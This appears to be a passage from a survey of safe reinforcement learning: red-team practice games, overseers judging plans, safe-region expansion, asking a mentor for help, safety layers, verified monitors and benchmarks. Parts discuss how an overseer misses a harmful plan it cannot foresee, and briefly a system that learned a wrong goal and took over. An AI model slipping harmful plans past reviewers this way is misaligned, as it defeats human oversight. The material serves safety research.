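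A second program, the red team, looks for situations in which the agent fails. Before each real episode, the agent plays a series of practice games in which the red team controls the environment. If the overseer judges the record of a game to be catastrophic, the agent receives a reward of −1, the red team receives +1, and the series starts again. The agent may act in the real world only after completing the whole series without a catastrophe. The hope is that if the red team can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. Christiano thinks this approach has serious problems and could not work on its own. Checking every possible environment would be more reliable, but the number of environments grows exponentially.

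The overseer should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. Without these conditions, the red team could win every game by having a shelf collapse on a worker regardless of what the robot did. As one reader of the post pointed out, no policy is safe if the environment can do anything and the overseer looks only at outcomes. So the overseer has to judge the decision itself, probably by asking whether the agent could have known it would lead to something bad.

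A person can make that judgement about a warehouse robot that drives off the loading bay. But suppose a far more capable system manages the whole building and moves drums of solvent to an empty space beside the battery chargers. The record shows a tidy warehouse and faster deliveries, so a reviewer who doesn't know that the solvent gives off flammable vapour will approve the move. Christiano recognises this problem and says that a team of people and AI that is more competent than the powerful system should judge it. The team also needs a way to find out what the system knows about its own actions, which Christiano calls the informed oversight problem.

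People who give rewards to a capable system face the same problem, since they would give the solvent plan a high score. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, argued that a very intelligent system with any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions, so it must be right every time or very nearly every time. The interviewer asked whether a system that learned the wrong goal in training and then took over would be a failure of oversight or a single catastrophic mistake. Ziegler thought it was a mixture of both, but mainly a matter of high stakes.

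An overseer has less to decide when approving or rejecting a plan than when scoring it. They don't have to work out how many late parcels are as bad as a scratched shelf, and they can leave most of the acceptable plans unranked. But they have to foresee the fire to reject the solvent plan, just as they would to give it a low score.

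## Starting from a small safe region and widening it

Someone who can't foresee the solvent fire may still be sure that a few things are harmless, such as driving slowly round an empty hall. In one family of methods, the agent starts with a few states, or a single policy, that people are confident is safe. It takes measurements there, works out what else must be safe, and takes more measurements in the larger region.

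### How the region grows

These methods need a safety function g, which gives each state a number that must not fall below a threshold h. The agent doesn't know g in advance, but it can measure it, with some error, wherever it goes. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent repeat four steps:

1. It estimates g in every state, with error bars that run from a lower bound l to an upper bound u. The estimates come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited points from measurements nearby and is less certain about points further away.
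2. It certifies every state whose worst plausible value is acceptable.
3. It looks for certified states where a good reading could certify new ones, and picks the one with the widest error bars. Such states tend to lie near the edge of the region.
4. It travels there through certified states, takes measurements and starts again.

The test in the second step is

$$l(s') - L\, d(s, s') \ge h$$

Here s′ is a state the agent has already certified, s is the new state, d(s, s′) is the distance between them, and L is the most that g can change per unit of distance. The agent must also be able to reach s and get back through certified states.

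### A ramp in one dimension

Suppose the warehouse robot has to find out how far it can drive down a ramp that gets steeper. Its safety is the number of degrees it could still tilt before tipping over, which must stay above 0. The engineers believe that this margin changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. At the top of the ramp the robot measures a margin of 1.0 ± 0.1, so the true value could be as low as 0.9. If it then fell as fast as possible, it would reach 0 after 0.45 m. The robot can therefore drive that far, and there it takes a second reading of 0.6 ± 0.1:

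$$\frac{1.0-0.1}{2} = 0.45 \qquad\qquad 0.45 + \frac{0.6-0.1}{2} = 0.70$$

The second reading extends the region to 0.70 m. The agent measures near the edge because more readings at the top would extend the region much less. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings at the top would halve the error to 0.05, which would move the first edge by only 2.5 cm.

The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks. A reading of 0.3 ± 0.1 at 0.70 m would add 10 cm, and a reading of 0.1 ± 0.1 would add nothing, although the ramp would probably still be safe a little further down.

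The safety guarantee depends on the assumed rate of 2 degrees per metre. If the true rate can reach 5, the margin at the first certified edge could be as low as 0.9 − 5 × 0.45 = −1.35, and the robot would tip over before taking its second reading. It could not have detected this danger from readings at the top of the ramp. If engineers had assumed a rate of 5 from the start, they would have allowed a first step of only 0.18 m, which is safe but slow if the true rate is 2.

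The robot also can't reach safe areas that are cut off from its starting point by unsafe ones. If the ramp has a dangerously steep stretch in the middle and a flat landing below, the robot will never certify the landing as safe, even if it could have reached it easily from another entrance. Wachi and Sui allow for this by comparing their agent with the best policy inside the largest region it could safely learn about from its starting point, though a better policy may exist elsewhere.

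### A simulated rover on Mars

An agent using Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, first widens the safe region without trying to earn reward, and then looks for reward inside it. Wachi and Sui proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and that its policy becomes nearly as good as the best one in that region.

Widening the region until all the error bars are narrow can waste a lot of time exploring states that won't increase the agent's reward. Wachi and Sui therefore added a test for stopping early. The agent assumes the lowest plausible reward for every certified state, and the highest for every uncertified state that might be safe. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified region, widening the region further can't help. A more practical version of the test also considers how likely each uncertified state is to be safe, but it has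 no proof that the final policy is nearly optimal.

They tested this on real elevation data from Mars, divided into a 40-by-30 grid. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees were unsafe, and the rewards followed a smooth random pattern. The table gives each method's total reward as a share of what a rover could earn if it knew the terrain and rewards in advance.

| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
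| SNO-MDP, early stopping with the full proof | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier method that seeks reward while it widens the region | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, no early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP, an earlier method that only widens the region | 0.34 |

None of the rovers took an unsafe action, so they differed only in efficiency. The simulation was favourable in some ways. The same move from the same square always had the same result, whereas a real rover's wheels can slip. Slope was also an ideal safety signal, because the rover could measure it and it usually changes gradually.

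### From safe places to safe policies

An agent can check each square in a grid of 1,200. A robot with many joints and a camera has far too many states to check individually, so later methods certify policies instead.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) has the agent learn a model of how its actions change the environment and estimate how uncertain that model is. The agent calculates a policy's expected cost under every model that fits the data, and it may use the policy only if the highest of these costs is within the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the plausible models put a policy's expected cost between 3 and 7. The agent can't use the policy yet, but it can if new data narrows the range to between 3 and 4.8. To narrow such ranges quickly, the agent picks permitted policies that lead it into situations where its model is uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes,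 it switches to pursuing reward.

As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the threshold, and that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by widening the set. The proof requires at least one policy that is safe from the start. It also assumes that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the dynamics and costs are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they can change. The number of episodes the proof requires grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by 64 or more. This number is for the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer episodes.

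In the experiments closest to the theory, the agent used Gaussian processes to learn to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a cart. It stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied only on its average model and ignored the uncertainty broke those limits. The cautious agent's safety came at the expense of some reward on the pendulum task.

As and colleagues then moved to tasks from Safety Gym in which the agent sees only camera images, and replaced the Gaussian processes with neural networks. A network with random initial weights cannot predict what is safe, so they gave every agent 200,000 steps of practice, less than 5% of the data, during which violations did not count. After that, their agent still violated the limits sometimes, but much less than the alternatives did. Outside a simulator, the practice would need a place where accidents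 do little harm, such as a fenced-off hall.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that engineers have trained in a simulator or on old data. Their method, SOOPER, uses it as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of what it would incur by taking the action and then switching to the fallback. If the threshold is 5, the cost so far is 2 and the estimate is 2.5, the agent may go ahead. If the estimate is 3.5, the fallback takes over. (The actual calculation discounts later costs.)

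The agent plans new policies inside its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty also encourages it to explore while it pursues reward.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent keeps its expected cost within the threshold in every episode, and that its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. Their assumptions are similar to those of As and colleagues, but they require more of the starting policy. With high probability, this fallback must have an expected cost no higher than that of the best safe policy from *every* state, including states it would never enter by itself. For example, a driver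 who is careful on dry roads but has never practised recovering from a skid would not meet this requirement.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the fallback policy had learned under slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the limits on all five and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. They also trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track to get past three tyres and reach a goal. Over five separate training runs, the car came to earn about twice as much reward as its fallback policy and stayed within its average cost limit throughout. This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator. However, the guarantee covers only expected totals, and the method requires a reset after each episode. They leave learning without resets to future work.

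### What the designer must supply

| Method | Safe start | Safety signal | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP | A set of safe states | Noisy readings of safety in the states it visits | Safety is smooth and changes at a limited, known rate |
| ActSafe | At least one policy within the threshold | A known cost function | Dynamics and costs are smooth, with known limits |
| SOOPER | A fallback policy that is at least as cautious as the best safe policy | A cost after each action | Dynamics and costs are smooth, with known limits |

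As Wachi and Sui point out, the methods need a safe start because the agent would otherwise have no acceptable first move, and they need regularity because it otherwise couldn't infer anything about states it hasn't visited.

Most of the list concerns physics and statistics. To widen the rover's region, designers only have to know that steep slopes are bad, how steep is too steep, and roughly how bumpy the ground is. They don't have to decide how much a photograph of a rock is worth compared with a broken wheel. In this respect, defining a safe region requires much less knowledge of what people want than specifying a reward does.

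The safety signal is the exception, because widening the region can't make the signal cover a harm it leaves out. If the warehouse robot's signal covers only tilt and collisions, the region will grow to include the floor in front of the fire exit. Widening can even make the omission worse, because the engineers then have a certificate of safety for a place where the robot should not be.

### When safety changes abruptly

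Critics can also question the regularity assumption. A robot that is safe one centimetre from the edge of the loading bay will fall if it moves two centimetres further. If its safety signal is the height of the floor beneath it, that height drops by a metre all at once at the edge, so no value of L is large enough.

The engineers can instead use the distance to the nearest edge. This distance changes by at most one metre for every metre the robot drives, so L is 1 and the method works. But they can choose this signal only if they already know that edges are dangerous and have a sensor that detects them. Human rules often have abrupt boundaries too. A robot may be allowed to drive up to the yellow line in front of a fire exit but not over it, even though the floor is the same on both sides.

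Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, rely on a similar assumption and defend it with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk of cancer as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a program that describes spots only by their size will go wrong. Plaut and colleagues rightly reply that a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar, but whoever writes that description has to know that something important happens at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues accept that finding a good description may be hard. Their method doesn't need an explicit description, only a way to tell how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

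### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem for an agent that has no safe start and no reason to think that similar actions have similar results. The agent faces two untried actions, one of which brings high reward forever and the other low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't go back if it picks wrongly. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result in this situation. Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that actions are reversible.

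*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that even a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous if the agent has to achieve it in every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward eventually gets as close as you like to the best it could achieve from wherever it is by then. Even an agent in a trap can meet this standard, since it can do no better from there.

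Their main assumption is that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof first establishes that the agent must try everything:

- Suppose there is some sequence of actions, such as driving off the loading bay, that the agent has the opportunity to try again and again, but that it tries only three times in its whole life.
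- Now imagine a second environment that is identical except that the fourth attempt brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment too.
- Since the agent never makes a fourth attempt, its experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both.
- In the second environment it keeps passing up the maximal reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal everywhere must therefore make a fourth attempt, and by the same argument a fifth, and so on without end.

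If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand attempts. With endless attempts, destruction is certain, so the agent can survive only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had such means. A robot behind a good fence is arguably another exception.

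The theorem doesn't specify how long destruction takes, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. It no longer applies once an engineer tells the robot that driving off the bay never leads to heaven. It also doesn't apply to methods that widen a safe region, because they try only what they can certify as safe, at the risk of missing something better beyond a gap they can't certify.

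An agent can also escape by weighing up its chances. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but that time may never come. An agent that maximises its expected reward tries the second action at the beginning. If it tries again at step 100 and gets 0, it estimates a chance of about 99% that the action will never give a reward. One more attempt would then reduce its expected value from 0.5 to at most about 0.455, so it stops trying and never finds out whether the action would have started giving a reward.

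### Practising where catastrophes are harmless

Trying every option is acceptable if the catastrophes aren't real. Earlier alignment research studied this as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses between options with unknown payoffs. During practice, the learner may pick catastrophic options because they are simulated or because people evaluate them without carrying them out. It must then settle on one option that almost never causes a catastrophe in real use.

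Learning to avoid rare catastrophes takes many trials because they seldom occur in practice. If the tolerated probability of catastrophe is τ, a standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to (b + 1/τ)², where b is the largest possible reward. For a tolerance of one in a million, that is about a trillion times some constant. A sharper analysis might remove the square, but the number would still be in the millions.

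A rough idea of where catastrophes happen helps enormously. Suppose the learner can practise on situations drawn from a guess about where each option is dangerous, and the guess never understates the true concentration of danger by more than a factor of a. The number of trials is then proportional to

$$\big(b + a(b + \epsilon)\big)^2$$

where ε is the shortfall in performance that the designer will accept. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 10, this comes to 144, and it no longer depends on how rare the catastrophes are. But the guess must contain some truth about every option and every dangerous situation. For the warehouse, somebody would have to suspect that cables, solvents and fire exits matter. The practice must also really be harmless, which it isn't if the system can affect anything outside the simulation.

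### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to earn the most reward, but it is more likely to hand over control for a while when it could learn a lot by watching the mentor. Because its initial uncertainty is limited, the probability of handing over falls to zero. They proved that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided its initial list of possibilities includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

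They tested a simplified version on ten-by-ten grids in which each square had a one-in-five chance of being a trap that deducted 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

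This mentor knew nothing about where the rewards were. Its knowledge of the traps was enough for Mentee to find and collect the rewards, so in this small world, knowing what to avoid took much less information than knowing what to pursue. Cohen and colleagues claim that Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor, not that Mentee is safe overall. It may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it draws the wrong conclusions from what it has seen.

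They also compare mentors with overseers who block dangerous actions, as in the Atari experiments. Blocking is better if the overseer can recognise danger. But in a complex environment, a person may avoid a dangerous plan only because it would never occur to them, and may not see what is wrong with it when an AI proposes it. For example, a reviewer who would approve moving the solvent beside the battery chargers might have worked in the warehouse for twenty years without ever putting it there.

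### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how rarely an agent can ask for help and still be safe. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

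They assume what they call local generalisation, which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do now:

$$\big|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π^m is the mentor's policy, x is the present situation and x′ is an earlier one.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are environments where it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 short sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe in each section. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a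 million rounds learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000. Asking once per section would have taught it the safe action everywhere, but for any shrinking rate of questions, some environments have too many sections for the agent to ask about each one.

The result changes if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, which Plaut and colleagues define using standard measures from learning theory. Roughly speaking, a rule such as "turn back when the battery falls below some level" is simple enough, while a list of ten thousand unrelated coin tosses is not. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already taken that action in a similar situation, and otherwise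 asks for help. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check limits the risk each mistake adds. For instance, 100 mistakes that each add at most a 0.01% risk add at most 1% in total. As the number of rounds grows, both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. The earlier guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, so they can count ending up in different states from the mentor as a catastrophe. An agent that avoids all such differences earns nearly as much as the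 mentor.

Under the proof's guarantee, the agent could still need to ask questions for a long time. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the formula limits the share of rounds with a question to about 3% after a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. With ten numbers, the limit is about 53%. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a practical system would need a much more compact description. These limits are for the worst case, and a real agent might ask much less often.

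As with other demonstrations, the mentor doesn't have to write anything down. But the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, and only if it asks the mentor for help at the right moments. A robot that judges similarity by a load's size and weight, but not its contents, will treat a drum of solvent like any other heavy parcel and won't ask.

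## Enforcing the limits during training and counting violations

Even a correct limit has no effect unless the training algorithm enforces it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test with a simulated robot on a small island, where touching the water would destroy it. At every step, the robot received its exact distance from the nearest water. Two standard RL agents learned to reach their goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning, because their algorithms had no way to use the limit.

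Suppose the warehouse engineers have listed every hazard correctly and now want the robot to stay within the limits while it learns. They can enforce those limits in four main ways.

| Method | When it acts | What it needs to know | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive penalty | After the average cost exceeds the limit | The cost of each step | Yes, it learns from them |
| Constrained policy update | Whenever the policy changes | The cost of each step | Yes, up to the limit and often beyond it |
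| Nearest safe action | Before each action | How an action changes the danger over one step | None if the predictions are accurate and the safety margin is wide enough |
| Verified monitor | Before each action | A correct model of movement, control and sensor error | None if the model is correct |

### Penalties and constrained updates

PPO-Lagrangian, the usual example of an adaptive penalty, adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a popular RL algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The multiplier sets the size of the penalty, which rises only after the robot has broken the limit, so violations are part of how the method works. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms with no model of the world and no store of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

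Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to prevent violations by checking each change to the policy in advance. It uses recent runs to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost, and then solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; u^\top\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)+b^\top\Delta\le d \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$$

Here Δ is the change to the network's weights, u and b are the estimated slopes of reward and cost, J_c(π) is the current expected cost, and d is the threshold. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, and H measures how much a change in the weights alters the robot's behaviour.

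Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per run and the current average is 24. CPO rejects a change estimated to add 3 unsafe steps and searches for one estimated to add at most 1. But the estimate is a straight line fitted to a limited number of runs. If the chosen change actually adds 4, the robot now averages 28, and CPO can correct this only at the next update.

Both methods limit averages, so they allow some violations even when they work perfectly. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) object in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually set the threshold above zero, which makes no sense for a limit such as never hitting a person. They add that choosing the threshold often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

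### Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, correct individual actions instead. They first train a small neural network on logs of past behaviour to predict how a safety signal, such as a temperature or a distance, will change over one step:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here c(s) is the present signal, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and g(s) is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. If the policy proposes an action that would take the signal above its limit C, a safety layer replaces it with the closest action that would not:

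$$a^{*} = a - k\,g(s), \qquad k=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top a-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

This formula assumes that at most one limit needs correcting at a time.

Suppose the edge of the loading bay is 5 m from a marked line, and the engineers set the limit at 4.8 m. The robot is at 4.5 m, and for the next second its policy proposes moving 0.6 m towards the edge and 0.4 m sideways, which would take it to 5.1 m. Only the movement towards the edge affects the signal, so g is (1, 0) and k is 0.3. The robot moves 0.3 m towards the edge, which takes it to the limit, and still moves 0.4 m sideways.

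Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which an agent steered a ball or a spaceship. With the layer, the agents broke no limits in any of the ten training runs per task. Penalising agents for going near the boundary worked much worse. With all six widths tested for the penalty zone, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation.

The count of zero doesn't include data collection. To train the predictor, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early if the agent broke a limit. Engineers with a real machine would need existing logs or somewhere safe to collect this data. The data also has to be varied. When the agent repeated one random action throughout each episode, the predictor became more accurate, but the safety layer worked less well.

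Looking one step ahead is not enough for a machine with a lot of momentum, such as the vehicle that could no longer stop before the wall. Dalal and colleagues therefore start the corrections early. In a corridor one unit wide, they set a margin of 0.05 units from each wall for the spaceship. The right margin depends on speed and braking, so engineers need to know some physics to choose it.

*CAPSULE* (2026) also corrects actions, using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. Across its simulated tasks, it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

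### Who sets the limits for a cooling system

Dalal and colleagues had data-centre cooling in mind as one physical application. In their account, the data centre's operator sets a maximum temperature, and the engineers can give the RL agent a lower maximum to leave room for error. If the temperature reaches the lower maximum, a cautious backup controller takes over until the system is well within its limits again. Dalal and colleagues describe such takeovers as an existing practice in critical systems, but they tested their own method only in simulation.

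Suppose the operator's limit is 27 °C and the engineers set the agent's limit at 25 °C. The 2-degree margin depends on how fast the room heats up and how quickly the backup can cool it. If tests show that the backup needs only 1 degree, the engineers can raise the agent's limit to 26 °C without asking the operator to reconsider the 27 °C limit. Each takeover wastes energy because the backup is less efficient, so the engineers have a reason to keep the margin small.

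This division of labour supports the view that limits can be easier to specify than rewards, because the operator doesn't have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of overheating is worth. But temperature is unusually convenient to limit because it changes gradually, a cheap sensor can measure it, and nobody wants the servers to overheat.

### Proving that an action is safe

A monitor can also account for later consequences and permit only actions that it can prove safe. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this for agents that take images as input. Before training, a theorem prover checks a rule for choosing safe actions against equations of motion. During training, an object detector finds the hazards in each image, and the monitor tests every proposed action against the rule and replaces any unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one.

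For a vehicle driving towards a wall, such a rule could be

$$vT+\tfrac12 aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}\;\le\; D-\epsilon$$

where v is the speed, a is the proposed acceleration, T is the time until the next decision, b is the braking power, D is the measured distance to the wall, and ε is the largest possible error in that measurement. The left side is the distance the vehicle covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop.

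Suppose a vehicle is 15 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. It makes a decision every half second and can brake at 8 m/s². If it accelerates at 4 m/s² until the next decision and then brakes, it needs 14.5 m to stop. With a perfect detector, the monitor would allow this. If the detector can be wrong by 1 m, only 14 m are certain, so the monitor blocks it. Staying at 10 m/s until the next decision requires 11.25 m, so the monitor allows it. But if the floor is wet and the brakes are half as strong as the model assumes, staying at 10 m/s actually requires 17.5 m. The monitor will still approve the action, and the vehicle will hit the wall.

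The safety proof therefore depends on four assumptions:

- The object detector locates every relevant object to within a known error.
- The agent starts in a safe state and always has at least one safe action available, as long as it has taken only safe actions so far.
- The equations for the environment cover everything that can actually happen.
- The model of the agent's controls covers everything the agent can actually do.

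In four simulated tasks, agents with the monitor took no unsafe actions during training, while agents trained with PPO alone took between 3,733 and 13,983. The monitored agents earned about the same reward in three tasks and considerably more in the fourth, following another vehicle at a fixed distance.

In one task, the agent had to collect X-shaped objects and avoid O-shaped ones. The monitor needed the positions of the agent and the Os, but not of the Xs, because collecting an X is never dangerous. Enforcing the limit therefore required less information than computing the reward, although the designers still had to know that Os were dangerous.

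### Whether a filter makes the agent worse at its task

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not reduce the reward an agent can eventually earn. A perfect filter overrides an action only when it could lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. Engineers might otherwise worry that frequent overrides would make the agent learn less.

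The argument compares two worlds, one with the filter and one without. A policy that is always safe never triggers the filter, so it earns the same reward in both. Any policy in the filtered world, once corrected, behaves like some safe policy in the unfiltered one. So the best reward in the filtered world equals the best reward any safe policy can earn. It may still be lower than what an unsafe policy could earn, since cutting across a forbidden aisle saves time. An overly cautious filter can also reduce the reward by blocking safe actions.

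Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal among pillars or drive round a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could stop without hitting anything. With this filter, the car had no collisions in training. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether each state was safe, and allowed some collisions, though fewer than CPO or an agent whose episode ended when it crashed. With either filter, the trained car performed at least as well as the unfiltered agents.

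The filter that prevented every collision needed a simulator accurate enough to test each action and a state known to be safe, which for a car in an empty arena was standing still. Standing still isn't always safe, since a robot that stops in front of a fire exit can block people's escape. The engineers must also keep the filter running after training, because an agent can learn to rely on it. For example, it might steer straight at a wall because the filter has always turned it away.

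### The 2019 baseline

Safety Gym gave researchers a standard way to compare methods. Its 18 environments with limits combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker called Doggo. They have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

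Ray and colleagues recorded the return and the cost per episode, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. A robot that causes a lot of damage earlier in training therefore has a high cost rate even if it behaves well at the end. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, each step with an unsafe contact added a cost of 1, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode.

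The table gives the results as a share of PPO's score with no limits. "Violation" covers only the cost above the limit at the end of training. TRPO is an older algorithm similar to PPO.

| Algorithm | Limits enforced? | Return | Cost rate | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | No | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | Yes | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
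| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed about 97% of the excess cost but lost three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues attribute this failure to errors in CPO's estimates. They rank any agent that meets the limit above any that doesn't, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO even though its return is less than a third as large.

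Meeting this limit is also a modest achievement. A robot that averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would meet it, yet would take 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training.

Part of the lost return comes from the algorithms rather than from the safety limits themselves. PPO taught the Doggo robot to walk when there were no limits, but PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.0 with the same robot. A robot that barely moves can easily avoid danger zones, and we can't infer much from its low score about how well a robot that walks safely could do.

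### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests still find no method that is both reliably safe and good at every task. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods on eight simulated tasks, each at three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 settings. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, usually ten times, and again set the limit at 25. The table covers PPO and four of the seven methods.

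| Method | Settings where the final policy met the limit | Settings where it earned the most of any policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS, which constrains each update | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which penalises costs above the limit | 71% | 8 |

PPO-Lagrangian is still the most reliable and still tends to earn little reward. Better tuning recovers some of the missing reward. On a block-pushing task, changing a general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Some of the trade-off between safety and reward is real, though. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPO-Lagrangian's limit from 25 to 15, the agents lost much more reward than they gained when the limit rose from 25 to 35.

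Comparing methods by reward alone can be misleading. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that two older constrained methods earned higher returns than their rivals but failed to find a policy within the limit. *CAPSULE* reports that TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward in a hopping task because it broke the limits.

Final scores also don't show what happens during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on a task in which a humanoid figure had to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that violations became much rarer late in training, so people working near a robot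 would face more risk early on.

When the agents had to learn from camera images instead of precise measurements, none of the methods tested learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and neither did PPO without limits. Final scores also varied by chance, and with only three training runs, the margin of error averaged about 40% of the score. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment in 2019, so their averages over 18 environments are more trustworthy than their results for any single one.

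### Perfect scores under the wrong limits

All these benchmarks count only the harms in their cost functions. In the easier goal-reaching tasks in Safety Gym, the arena contains a vase, but the cost function doesn't count hitting it. A robot could knock it over in every episode and still have a perfect safety record. The designers left the vase out of the cost function on purpose, but engineers can make the same omission by accident.

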